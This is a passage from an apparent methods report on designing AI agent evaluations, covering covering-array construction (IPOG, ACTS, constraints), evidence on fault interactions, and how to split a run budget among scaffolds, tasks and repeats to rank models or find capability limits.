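The number of rows in a covering array depends mainly on its strength and the number of levels per factor, and much less on the number of factors. With ten five-level factors, each extra unit of strength multiplies the number of rows by five or six. For six-level factors at strength 4, NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists 1,628 rows for 5 factors, 3,713 for 10 and 6,015 for 20, so each doubling of the number of factors adds a little over 2,000 rows. An evaluator who is unsure whether a factor matters can therefore usually include it, but should be more careful about giving it a sixth level or moving from pairs to triples. Software testers often stop at pairs or triples because most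 known faults involve only a few settings.

### How a program builds an array

One widely used method is in-parameter-order, or IPO, which adds one factor at a time. It originally covered only pairs, and Lei and colleagues extended it to any strength as IPOG:

```
list = every combination of the first t factors
for each remaining factor F:
    missing = all t-way combinations that include F
              and factors already in the list
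    for each row in list:                  # horizontal growth
        add the level of F that covers the most of missing
        remove the newly covered combinations from missing
    for each combination left in missing:  # vertical growth
        fit it into a row with blank entries, or add a row
```

To cover every pair in the agent example, the program starts with all nine combinations of scaffold and tools. It then adds the token budget, which creates 18 new pairs, nine with the scaffold and nine with the tools. It goes down the list and gives each combination the budget that covers the most missing pairs. In this example, it breaks ties by choosing the smaller budget.

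| | Scaffold | Tools | Budget added | New pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | simple loop | shell | small | 2 |
| 2 | simple loop | shell, browser | medium | 2 |
| 3 | simple loop | shell, browser, domain tools | large | 2 |
| 4 | planner with rater | shell | medium | 2 |
| 5 | planner with rater | shell, browser | small | 2 |
| 6 | planner with rater | shell, browser, domain tools | small | 1 |
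| 7 | vendor scaffold | shell | large | 2 |
| 8 | vendor scaffold | shell, browser | small | 1 |
| 9 | vendor scaffold | shell, browser, domain tools | medium | 2 |

Horizontal growth covers 16 of the 18 pairs. The large budget has not yet appeared with the planner or with the browser tool set. In vertical growth, the program adds a tenth row with the planner and the large budget and leaves the tools blank. It then fills the blank with the browser tool set, which covers the other missing pair. The program would then add helper models in the same way.

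Nine rows would have been enough for these three factors. The program used a tenth because it chose the small budget in row 5, where the small and large budgets each covered two new pairs. Choosing the large budget would have let the remaining rows cover every pair. IPOG makes each choice without looking ahead, so it is fast but may not find the shortest list.

Other methods choose a whole row at a time. According to *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016), finding the row that covers the most missing combinations is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. Programs therefore use shortcuts here too. Even choosing the best row every time doesn't guarantee the smallest array.

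NIST's free tool ACTS (Advanced Combinatorial Testing System) includes IPOG and several variants. According to NIST's *User Guide for ACTS*, the tool handles strengths from 1 to 6. *Combinatorial Modeling and Test Case Generation for Industrial Control Software using ACTS* (2018) found that the variant IPOG-F produced smaller test sets than IPOG on average but took longer. For three programs, IPOG-F took more than an hour, while IPOG finished in under two minutes. An evaluator of agents should usually accept that delay, because each row saved avoids 500 runs, which would cost about $920 at HAL's average price. For the same reason, it makes sense to try several variants and keep the shortest list.

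Finished arrays often contain blanks that any level can fill without reducing coverage. ACTS fills them at random by default. An evaluator looking for the upper limit of a model's capability could instead fill them with the settings most likely to help, such as a large token budget.

### Impossible combinations

Some agent configurations can't run. Suppose the vendor scaffold accepts only its own developer's models, and the "different model" helper setting uses a model from another company. Row 9 of the nine-row array then can't run. Deleting it would also remove five possible pairs, such as the vendor scaffold with a browser, because no other row contains them.

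The evaluator can repair the array by changing row 9 to use no helper model and adding a tenth row: planner, browser, small budget and different model. These ten configurations cover all 53 possible pairs. ACTS can do this automatically if the evaluator states the rule in the input file:

```
[System]
Name: agent_example

[Parameter]
Scaffold (enum) : loop, planner, vendor
Tools (enum) : shell, browser, domain
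Budget (enum) : small, medium, large
Helper (enum) : none, copy, different

[Constraint]
Scaffold = "vendor" => Helper != "different"
```

*Using binary decision diagrams for constraint handling in combinatorial interaction testing* (2019) explains that the version of IPOG with constraints checks that a row is still valid whenever it adds a level. When there are many rules, this works better than repairing a finished list by hand, because rules can combine to exclude pairs that no single rule mentions. For example, if a vendor scaffold accepts only its developer's model, and outsiders can use that model only with safeguards on, then outsiders can't run the vendor scaffold with safeguards off. Constraints also make it harder to find the smallest array. Serra and colleagues note that, even with on/off factors, covering pairs changes from an easy problem to an NP-hard one once some pairs are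 forbidden.

Evaluators may discover an impossible combination only when a configuration crashes. They should not record the crash as a score of zero, since the model couldn't attempt the tasks. They also need to test the row's other pairs in a configuration that runs. A constraint should exclude only combinations that can't run, because excluding those that merely look unpromising could hide the interaction that the array is meant to find.

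A factor may also have no meaning in some configurations. For example, the number of raters matters only in a scaffold that has raters. Grömping distinguishes this case from a blank that any level can fill. One solution is to add a "not applicable" level and a constraint that requires this level for every scaffold without raters.

### Unequal levels and new scaffolds

An evaluator may have seven scaffolds to try but only two safeguard settings. According to NIST's *Covering Array Library* (2016), most practical problems have factors with unequal numbers of levels, which a *mixed-level* covering array allows. To cover every t-way combination, the array needs at least as many rows as the product of the t largest numbers of levels, so one factor with many levels can determine the size of the whole array. Lei and colleagues tested FireEye on aircraft collision-avoidance software with twelve factors,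 two of which had ten values. Covering every pair took 100 rows, which is the minimum possible because those two factors alone have 100 combinations.

The same rule shows what a new scaffold costs. Adding a fourth scaffold to the example raises the minimum from 3 × 3 = 9 rows to 4 × 3 = 12. The evaluator can keep the nine existing rows and their results, and add three:

| | Scaffold | Tools | Token budget | Helper models |
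|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | new scaffold | shell | small | second copy |
| 11 | new scaffold | shell, browser | large | different model |
| 12 | new scaffold | shell, browser, domain tools | medium | none |

The new scaffold now appears with every level of the other three factors. The three new rows take 1,500 runs, whereas adding the scaffold to the full grid would take 27 more configurations and 13,500 runs. Other ways of matching the levels would also cover the pairs, but these rows include combinations of tools, budget and helper that are not in the first nine.

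ACTS has an "extend" mode that adds rows to an existing list when the evaluator introduces new levels or factors. Reusing the old results assumes that nothing else has changed. If the provider has updated the model since the first tests, the evaluator should rerun a few of the old rows before comparing the old results with the new ones.

### Stronger coverage for chosen factors

An evaluator may suspect that a few factors interact strongly while the rest matter less. ACTS can apply different strengths to different groups of factors. Suppose the evaluator wants to cover every pair of levels among ten three-level factors, plus every combination of scaffold, tools and token budget. Those three factors have 27 combinations, so the array needs at least 27 rows. Grömping describes a construction that uses exactly 27 rows and can hold up to 13 three-level factors.

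Covering every triple among all ten factors would take at least 39 rows. The rows for each of the three scaffolds must contain every pair of levels of the other nine factors, which takes 13 rows per scaffold. Covering pairs alone takes 7,000 runs, covering pairs plus the chosen triple takes 13,500, and covering all triples would take at least 19,500.

The evaluator has to choose the group before seeing the results, and may choose the wrong one. Scaffold, tools and token budget are a reasonable first guess. A planner may need more tokens than a simple loop before its planning helps, and a browser can add long pages to the text the agent rereads.

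### Numerical factors

A covering array needs a short list of values for each setting, but a token budget or a temperature can take any value in a range. The evaluator has to pick a few, and the array doesn't cover the values between or beyond them. For example, no model completed AISI's simulated network attack with less than 30 million tokens, so an array with budgets of 5, 10 and 20 million would have covered every pair and still missed the capability.

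Levels are more useful when they fall on both sides of a point where the agent's behaviour changes. This is presumably why one measure of separation in the ACTS guide's aircraft example has the values 399, 400, 499 and 500. If an agent's scaffold summarises the conversation at 130,000 tokens, one budget could end the run before the first summary and another could allow several.

An evaluator can also use the array for the settings with distinct options and search separately over the numeric ones. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) combined the two methods to look for situations in which a simulated self-driving car fails. An evaluator of agents could run the array at one ordinary temperature, then try other temperatures on the few configurations that did best.

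If long runs can stand in for shorter ones, the evaluator could run all nine rows with the large token budget and read off the results for the two smaller budgets. This would still take 4,500 runs, but it would test 27 configurations instead of nine, covering all 54 pairs and 90 of the 108 triples instead of 36. All the runs would be long, however. At the earlier price of $12.50 for reading 10 million tokens, they would cost about $56,000, compared with about $19,000 for the 1,500 long runs in the original array.

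## Do covering arrays work for capabilities as they do for software faults?

Covering arrays are only partly suited to testing capabilities. Software testers can stop at a low strength because records of past failures show that a few settings are usually enough to trigger a fault. Nobody has similar records for agents. The method is also weaker for capabilities than for faults because an agent may succeed only some of the time, and its best performance may depend on many settings at once. An array is still a good starting point for finding strong configurations.

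### How many settings it takes to trigger a fault

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to hold at once for a program to fail. If a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes, the count is two, and any set of tests that covers every pair of settings will reveal the fault. They analysed 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for scientific data, and compared the results with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server.

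NIST's 2010 guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing* adds data on network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance program. The table gives the percentage of failures that involved at most the stated number of settings.

| System | 1 setting | 2 settings | 3 settings | 4 settings | 5 settings | 6 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
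| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

Researchers had planted the faults in the collision-avoidance program, while the faults in the other systems arose naturally. Testing every pair of settings would have revealed between 53% and 97% of the failures, depending on the system, and no failure needed a combination of more than six settings to trigger it. According to NIST's *Our Research Program*, later work found the same or nearly the same limit in thousands of failure reports.

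The system most like an AI agent in this literature is Remote Agent, which planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study in which all-pairs tests found over 80% of two kinds of planning flaw, but only about half of the bugs in the planner's engine and interface.

The structure of code may explain these low numbers. A program chooses what to do next at branches, and most branches check very few variables. Among 7,685 branch conditions in aircraft software, 74% involved one variable and 98% involved three or fewer, although one involved 19. Most of the recorded failures were more complex than this, perhaps because testing and use remove the simple faults first. *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (Kacker and Kuhn, 2016) combined these two ideas in a model that closely reproduced the observed failure counts.

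This explanation applies to an agent's scaffold, which is ordinary code, but not to the model inside it. Anything in the prompt can affect what the model does next, so there is no similar reason to expect its successes to depend on only a few settings.

### Failures that nobody recorded

Failure records include only faults that someone has found. A fault that occurs only when eight settings, each with three levels, are all at particular levels would appear in about one in 6,561 random configurations. People could use the software for years without triggering it, so the lack of recorded failures involving more than six settings is weaker evidence than it seems. Jeff Lei, who helped develop the IPOG method, noted in a 2008 magazine interview, DDJ's *Conversations*, that the evidence was retrospective and covered known faults.

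The records also leave out many known failures. Only 109 of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices gave enough detail to count the conditions involved. The missing cases may have involved more conditions, since Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff found that bugs that are hard to reproduce tend to involve more factors. The browser and server data, however, may overstate the number of conditions. When a report was unclear, the researchers counted conditions that may not have been necessary, so some failures listed at five or six conditions may have needed fewer.

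Comparisons with exhaustive testing avoid much of this problem because they don't depend on what users reported. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* cites several studies in which tests covering every combination of four to six settings found all the faults that exhaustive testing found. But NIST doesn't guarantee that the method finds every defect, and exhaustive testing is practical only for small systems.

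This evidence supports high-strength arrays much more than it supports the nine-row array in the agent example, which covers only pairs. NIST warns that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% or more of bugs. Harman, Yoo and their co-authors also found that higher-strength test sets revealed more faults.

Unrecorded cases are a bigger problem for capabilities than for software faults. A software fault can cause a crash that someone reports, but a missed capability looks like an ordinary low score. Nobody will find out that another configuration would have succeeded unless someone builds and tests it.

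### Earlier uses on AI

Most uses of combinatorial testing in AI have concerned data. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contained a closed loop, how dense the writing was, and the image's position on a map learned by another network. An image counted as uncovered if any pair of its factor values never appeared together in a training image. With digits rotated by 45 degrees, the network recognised 49% of the covered images and 18% of the uncovered ones.

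Missing pairs therefore helped predict where the network would fail, but only because the researchers had included the right factors. Their early experiments left out map position and found no relationship between coverage and error, because the loop and density factors hardly changed when an image was rotated. Someone evaluating agents could likewise cover every pair of the listed factors and learn little if the list omits one that matters.

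*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) used missing combinations to choose which examples people should label for training. Across six data sets, its best method performed about as well as an established one that selects examples on which several models disagree.

In *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution* (2024), Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues at IBM considered a problem closer to choosing agent configurations: designing a language-model system that summarises computer code. Different prompts, inputs, model settings and processing steps gave about 200,000 possible designs. The researchers recommend having a person judge about 30 summaries per design, at about five minutes each. Judging every design this way would take 500,000 hours, but a set of 12 designs that covered every pair of settings would take 30 hours.

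Ackerman and colleagues propose two ways to use the results. Comparing the 12 scores directly identifies the best of the tested designs but gives no information about the untested ones. Fitting a statistical model to the scores can show which settings matter most and predict how untested designs would score.

The second approach needs more data than the smallest array provides. Four factors with three levels each have eight separate effects, and estimating those plus the overall average takes all nine scores in the nine-row array. A model with only separate effects will therefore fit those scores perfectly, even if the factors interact strongly. The planner might work well with the browser in row 2, but the analysis could attribute the result to the token budget.

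No published assessment of AI agents appears to have used a covering array to choose its configurations. The nearest example is *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve documents before answering questions. It tested 167 configurations of eight factors, some of them from a Plackett-Burman design, which is a small set of configurations for finding which of many factors have large effects. The 167 configurations were enough to estimate the interactions between all 28 pairs of factors, although some estimates were imprecise. One interaction explained about a fifth of the variation that the other effects did not.

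### When an agent succeeds only some of the time

Many software faults appear every time their conditions hold, so one test per row is enough to reveal them. An agent may succeed at a task once and then fail it nine times with the same configuration. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one success in n independent attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in one attempt | Chance in five attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
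|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 149 |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 299 |

Suppose an agent can complete a simulated network attack 10% of the time, but only when it has both the planner and the tool set that adds a browser. Only row 2 of the nine-row array has that pair. With five attempts per row, the evaluator would miss the capability 59% of the time, even though the array covers every pair. If the agent needed only the large token budget, three rows would include it, and the evaluator would detect the capability 79% of the time over their 15 attempts.

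This problem affects average scores over many tasks much less. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time on each of 100 tasks would produce about 50 successes in 500 runs. Rare successes are easy to miss when the evaluator cares about one or two decisive tasks, but the evaluator may be able to repeat those tasks more often, since 29 attempts at a task in each of nine rows take only 261 runs.

Some software faults are intermittent too, so the contrast with software isn't absolute. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that combinatorial testing may be less effective for programs whose behaviour depends on the order of events, which is true of most agents. One early mistake can change the rest of a run, so covering the settings doesn't cover everything that can happen during a run.

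### When the best result needs many settings to be right

Two bad settings may be enough to cause a software fault, whatever the other settings are, but an agent may need a good scaffold, the right tools, enough tokens and a suitable helper model all at once to perform at its best. The table compares the nine-row array with nine different configurations chosen at random from the 81. It assumes that the best score appears whenever certain factors have the right levels, and that the evaluator has no idea in advance which levels those are.

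| Factors that must have the right level | Chance that the array includes the best score | Chance with nine random configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 98% |
| 2 | 100% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 11% | 11% |

The array is certain to include the best configuration if that depends on only two factors, but if it depends on all four, the chance is one in nine, no better than choosing the same number of configurations at random. The chance can be much smaller when there are more factors. Fourteen rows can cover every pair of settings for ten three-level factors, but if all ten had to be right, the chance of including the best configuration would be about 1 in 4,200.

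The array still supports a limited negative conclusion. If every row fails after enough attempts to make bad luck an unlikely explanation, then no pair of the tested settings is enough on its own for success. But the agent could succeed in one of the 72 untested configurations.

### Why a few factors may be enough

Ackerman and colleagues rely on the *sparsity-of-effects principle*, a rule of thumb from experimental design that single factors and interactions among two or three factors usually explain most of the differences in a result. If this is true of agents, the chances in the last two rows of the table will seldom matter.

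This principle can hold for rates as well as for faults. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and colleagues (2026) measured how often image and text classifiers stayed correct when the inputs were distorted, for example by blurring or brightening a picture. They predicted the results for three or four distortions from tests with only one or two, with an overall error below 7%. This took 60% to 80% fewer model calls than running all the tests. But they studied classifiers rather than agents, and predictions that are accurate on average can still miss an exceptional combination.

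*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) provides more direct evidence because it tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold features, with planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection each switched on or off. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need facts from several documents, adding up the five features' separate effects explained 92% of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's scores. Adding interactions between pairs of features made predictions worse for configurations left out of the fit, because the extra terms fitted noise.

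Tools accounted for much of this regularity. Every configuration with tools scored at least 0.142, and none without them scored above 0.099. Any array covering all pairs would have included both kinds of configuration and, noise aside, shown the difference.

Judging each feature separately, and keeping only those whose average contribution was positive, would also have come close to the best score. On HotpotQA, this rule would keep tools, structured reasoning and reflection, which scored 0.220 over ten repeats, compared with 0.233 for tools alone, the best configuration in those tests. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, it would also keep memory and score 0.420, compared with 0.430 for the best combination. The average contributions come from the full grid, however, and a short array would estimate them less accurately.

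Liu's results also include exceptions that matter to an evaluator looking for an upper limit. Some features lowered the score in one combination and raised it in another. Tentative evidence also suggests that three features together gave a gain that their separate and paired effects didn't explain. The best choice of features changed with the model too. Adding reflection to tools lowered the 8B model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised the 70B model's from 0.369 to 0.441. Most of the models were small, and each run had at most four reasoning steps, so the results may not apply to strong agents on long tasks.

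There are two further reasons to think low-strength arrays could work for agents. First, some low scores come from ordinary software faults, such as OpenCode's failure to let Qwen continue after a cut-off response. That fault involved one model and one scaffold, so an array with model and scaffold as factors would have included the pair. Second, a ready-made scaffold combines many design decisions in a single level. If its developers made most of those decisions well, the evaluator has fewer separate settings to get right.

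### Using the array as a first screen

An evaluator can also run the array first and then search around its best rows. The nine-row array suits this unusually well because every configuration in the grid, including the best one, is either in the array or one change away from a row. Each row has eight neighbours that differ from it in one setting. Any two rows share at most one setting, so no configuration is a neighbour of both. The rows and their neighbours therefore make 9 × 9 = 81 configurations, which is the whole grid.

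Running the nine rows and then the eight neighbours of the highest-scoring one takes 17 configurations, or 8,500 runs. At HAL's average price, this costs about $16,000, compared with $75,000 for the full grid. Also running the neighbours of the second- and third-best rows would raise the cost to about $30,000.

This screen works well if each correct setting improves the score, because a row with three of the four correct settings should then stand out. If the agent succeeds only when all four are correct, that row will fail like the others, and the results won't show where to search next. Scores that measure partial progress, such as the number of attack stages the agent completed, would make that row easier to detect.

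With more factors, the best configuration is likely to be further from the nearest row. For ten three-level factors, 14 rows and their neighbours make up at most 294 of the 59,049 possible configurations. The evaluator could still use the best rows as starting designs for an automated search, which can change several settings at once.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A full grid of agent results would show how many factors interact at once. In the four-factor example, an evaluator could run all 81 configurations with a strong model on 100 difficult tasks, five times each. Apart from their overall average, the 81 scores contain 80 independent comparisons. Eight of these involve one factor, 24 involve two, 32 involve three and 16 involve all four. The analysis would show how much of the variation in scores each group accounts for.

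The analysis has to separate real interactions from noise, especially since 48 of the 80 comparisons involve three or four factors. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) uses a measure that subtracts the variation expected from noise. The researchers examined only single factors and pairs because their sample was small, and they required any effect to appear again in a larger test and on new models and data. A grid of agent results would need enough runs to examine interactions among three or more factors, and any effects found should meet the same requirement.

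It would also need a strict definition of a three-way interaction. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) compares the score for three changes together with the baseline plus their separate effects. Any difference counts as a three-way interaction, even if only two of the changes interact. For three changes A, B and C, a stricter measure also removes the effects of pairs:

I = s(ABC) − s(AB) − s(AC) − s(BC) + s(A) + s(B) + s(C) − s(none).

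Suppose the baseline is 20 points, each change adds 5, and A and B together add another 10. With all three changes, the score is 45. The simpler calculation gives a three-way interaction of 10 points, while the stricter one gives zero. The distinction matters because a strength-2 array always includes the pair A and B but may not include all three changes together.

The evaluator could then use the finished grid to test the array method. The 81 configurations contain 72 different sets of nine that cover every pair. For each set, the evaluator would compare the best of its nine scores with the best of all 81, scoring the winners on fresh runs to avoid the winner's curse. If the array's winner was usually within a point or two of the grid's, nine rows would be enough for that model and kind of task. If it was often far behind, the evaluator could repeat the calculation with the follow-up search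 or with 27-row arrays.

One such grid wouldn't answer the question for every agent. The 8B model in Liu's study did best with tools alone on HotpotQA but needed three features on GSM8K. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with several models and kinds of task, including some long tasks where success is rare.

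## How should a fixed budget be divided among configurations, tasks and repeats?

An evaluator with a budget of 4,500 runs could test nine configurations on 100 tasks with five repeats, 45 configurations on the same 100 tasks once each, or one configuration on 900 tasks with five repeats. The best choice depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. Extra scaffolds usually help more than extra tasks or repeats when the goal is to rank models. To find the upper limit of one model's capability, it makes sense to test many configurations with a few runs each and use most of the budget on the best few.

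### Why more tasks may not fix a ranking

*Generalizability theory* splits the variation in test scores by cause. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for tests of people, where a student's mark can depend on which questions came up and who graded the answers. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks, nine of them from HAL.

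For each HAL benchmark, they treated the log-odds of success as a sum. It includes the difficulty of the task, the ability of the model, the strength of the scaffold, and an interaction for each pair of these. They estimated how much each part varies, then calculated how reliably a given design ranks models:

R = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/n_t + V_MS/n_s + V_E/(n_t · n_s)).

Here n_t is the number of tasks and n_s the number of scaffolds. V_M is the variance in the models' average ability, V_MT measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, and V_MS measures how much they differ in which scaffolds suit them. V_E is the remaining variance, including luck in a single run. R is 1 if the measured ranking depends only on lasting differences between models, and near 0 if it depends almost entirely on luck and the choice of tasks and scaffolds. A scaffold's overall strength doesn't appear in the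 formula, because a scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change their order, as long as every model runs in it.

Suppose V_M is 1, V_MT is 1, V_MS is 0.5 and V_E is 3.29, the standard residual variance for pass-or-fail results on the log-odds scale. With one scaffold and 100 tasks,

R = 1 / (1 + 1/100 + 0.5/1 + 3.29/100) ≈ 0.65.

| Scaffolds | Tasks in each | Runs per model | Reliability |
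|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.65 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.67 |
| 3 | 33 | 99 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 14 | 98 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.79 |

With one scaffold, the 0.5 stays in the denominator however many tasks the evaluator adds. Using three scaffolds reduces it to 0.17 with the same number of runs. If scores are normally distributed, two randomly chosen models will be ranked correctly about 80% of the time at a reliability of 0.65 and about 86% of the time at 0.81.

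For a fixed number of runs, reliability peaks when V_MT/n_t equals V_MS/n_s, which here means about seven scaffolds and 14 tasks. But most of the gain comes from the first three scaffolds, and the formula leaves out the staff time needed to connect and debug each scaffold.

### How reliable the leaderboard's rankings are

Hardy and colleagues found that HAL ranks particular pairs of model and scaffold very reliably, at 0.94 to 0.99. For the underlying models, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. Six of the nine benchmarks show the pattern:

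| Benchmark | Pairs of model and scaffold | Models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GAIA | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

These rankings are therefore much more reliable for choosing an agent to use than for deciding which model is better. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline.

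Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match between two scaffolds. The estimated agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. In Zhang and colleagues' small τ-bench comparison, described earlier, GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and finished last of three models in another.

These estimates are very uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for agreement is 0.004 to 0.58 on Online-Mind2Web and 0.63 to 0.95 on CORE-Bench Hard. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, only one of 13 models ran in both scaffolds. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a smaller analysis of five models, four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks, estimated a reliability of 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. The exact ceiling for any one benchmark is therefore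 uncertain, but if scaffolds suit some models better than others, adding tasks can't average that difference away.

Reliability also depends on which models are being compared. If the models in the example were more alike, with V_M at 0.25 instead of 1, the reliability of the design with one scaffold and 100 tasks would drop from 0.65 to 0.32. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a reliability figure from last year's models holds for a new, closely matched group.

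An assessment can rank models reliably and still give unreliable scores. If a decision depends on whether a model scores above 50%, an easy set of tasks or a strong scaffold can change the answer even if it helps every model equally, so variation in task difficulty and scaffold strength also counts as error. If task difficulty has a variance of 4 and scaffold strength a variance of 1 in the example, and the two don't interact, the reliability of the score is only 0.39 with one scaffold and 100 tasks, and 0.59 with three scaffolds and 33 tasks. Score reliability was near zero on several HAL benchmarks, and Hardy and colleagues conclude that the data can't support reliable absolute scores.

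For claims about agents' work in general, evaluators can also spread their tasks over more benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues project that using all nine HAL benchmarks instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, would raise the reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of HAL runs cost over $47,000, but running only 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost about $8,100 and still give a reliability of about 0.71. For a narrower claim, such as one about cyberattacks, evaluators should combine several security benchmarks rather than add unrelated ones such as airline booking and web shopping.

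### More tasks or more repeats?

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much precision repeats can add by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, with two different prompts. With N tasks and r repeats, the variance of the average score is

(B + W/r) / N,

where B is the variance in success rates between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Extra repeats shrink only W, while extra tasks shrink both. Even unlimited repeats would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five.

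These were single answers rather than long agent runs, but the agent results described earlier support the same conclusion. Two runs of a task with success probability p disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so W is half the share of tasks that flip. When researchers reran agents on difficult software repairs, about 13% of outcomes flipped, so W is about 0.065. If the average score is near 50%, B is about 0.185, and unlimited repeats would again narrow the interval by about 14%.

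New tasks are therefore the better purchase when they are cheap. When they are expensive, Zhou and colleagues give the best number of repeats as

r = √(W · c_task / (B · c_run)),

where c_task is the cost of adding a task and c_run the cost of one run. If writing and checking a task costs a hundred times as much as running it, the agent figures above give about six repeats. Many agent tasks need a purpose-built test environment, so the usual five repeats may often be reasonable.

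No standard number of tasks is enough for every benchmark. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed published results with fewer tasks to see how many were needed to settle comparisons between agents. On AppWorld, 15% of the tasks were enough, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% left too many comparisons unresolved.

Repeats matter more when the claim covers only the tasks in the test. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. When an evaluator runs a fixed benchmark in full, the choice of tasks adds no error, and only random variation between runs remains. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of each task would give the same result, one run per task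 gives the exact score, but an evaluator can't know this from a single run. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task to find out.

Claims about consistency also require repeats. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on tests of 14 models with five runs per task, points out that two agents with the same average score can fail in different ways. An agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks is easier to work around than one that fails a different 30% each time.

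### Moving runs to the best configurations

An unusually good match between a model and one scaffold counts as noise in the formula for ranking models, but an evaluator estimating a model's upper limit wants to find such matches. If a model scores 30% in two scaffolds and 60% in a third, its average is 40%, but its upper limit is at least 60%. Measuring the two weaker scaffolds more precisely would not improve the estimate of that limit.

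*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested an uneven split of tasks among scaffolds. Each search proposed 80 scaffolds. The method ran the first ten working scaffolds on all 300 search tasks and each later one on only 60, of which 54 were the same for every scaffold. It then compared the candidates in knockout rounds, a form of successive halving, and reused the earlier results. Across four benchmarks and two search programs, this took about half as many runs as testing every scaffold in full. On separate test tasks, the chosen scaffolds averaged 70.8% with one search program, compared with 69.7% under full testing, and 72.3% with the other, compared with 70.9%. With only three searches per setting, the small lead could be luck, but the reduction in runs seems real. Skipping the final rounds lowered the average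 by 1.7 points.

Giving every configuration the same tasks makes comparisons less noisy. Suppose two configurations each solve about half of 60 tasks, and their results on the same task have a correlation of 0.6. The standard error of the difference between their scores is about 6 percentage points if they share the tasks and 9 if each gets its own random set.

Luo and colleagues chose the shared tasks from those that some early scaffolds passed and others failed. Choosing them at random instead made the result 2.9 points worse. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities should be careful with this method, because a task that every early scaffold fails looks uninformative and would probably be dropped, even though it may be the task that matters most.

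The same problem affects the choice of repeats. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) gives more repeats to tasks whose outcomes vary more, which is a good way to estimate an average. But if the agent solves a task 2% of the time, its outcomes vary little and it would get few repeats, even though the evaluator needs far more repeats than for most tasks to see even one success.

For the four-factor example, an evaluator could spend 4,500 runs like this:

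| Stage | Configurations | Tasks | Repeats | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of the covering array | 9 | 100 | 1 | 900 |
| Neighbours of the best row | 8 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| Three leading configurations | 3 | 100 | 6 | 1,800 |
| Winner, on held-out tasks | 1 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |

This plan takes no more runs than the nine-row array with five repeats, but it tests 17 configurations instead of nine and gives the winner 20 attempts at each held-out task. If the winner solves one of those tasks 10% of the time, the evaluator has an 88% chance of seeing at least one success in 20 attempts, compared with 41% in five.

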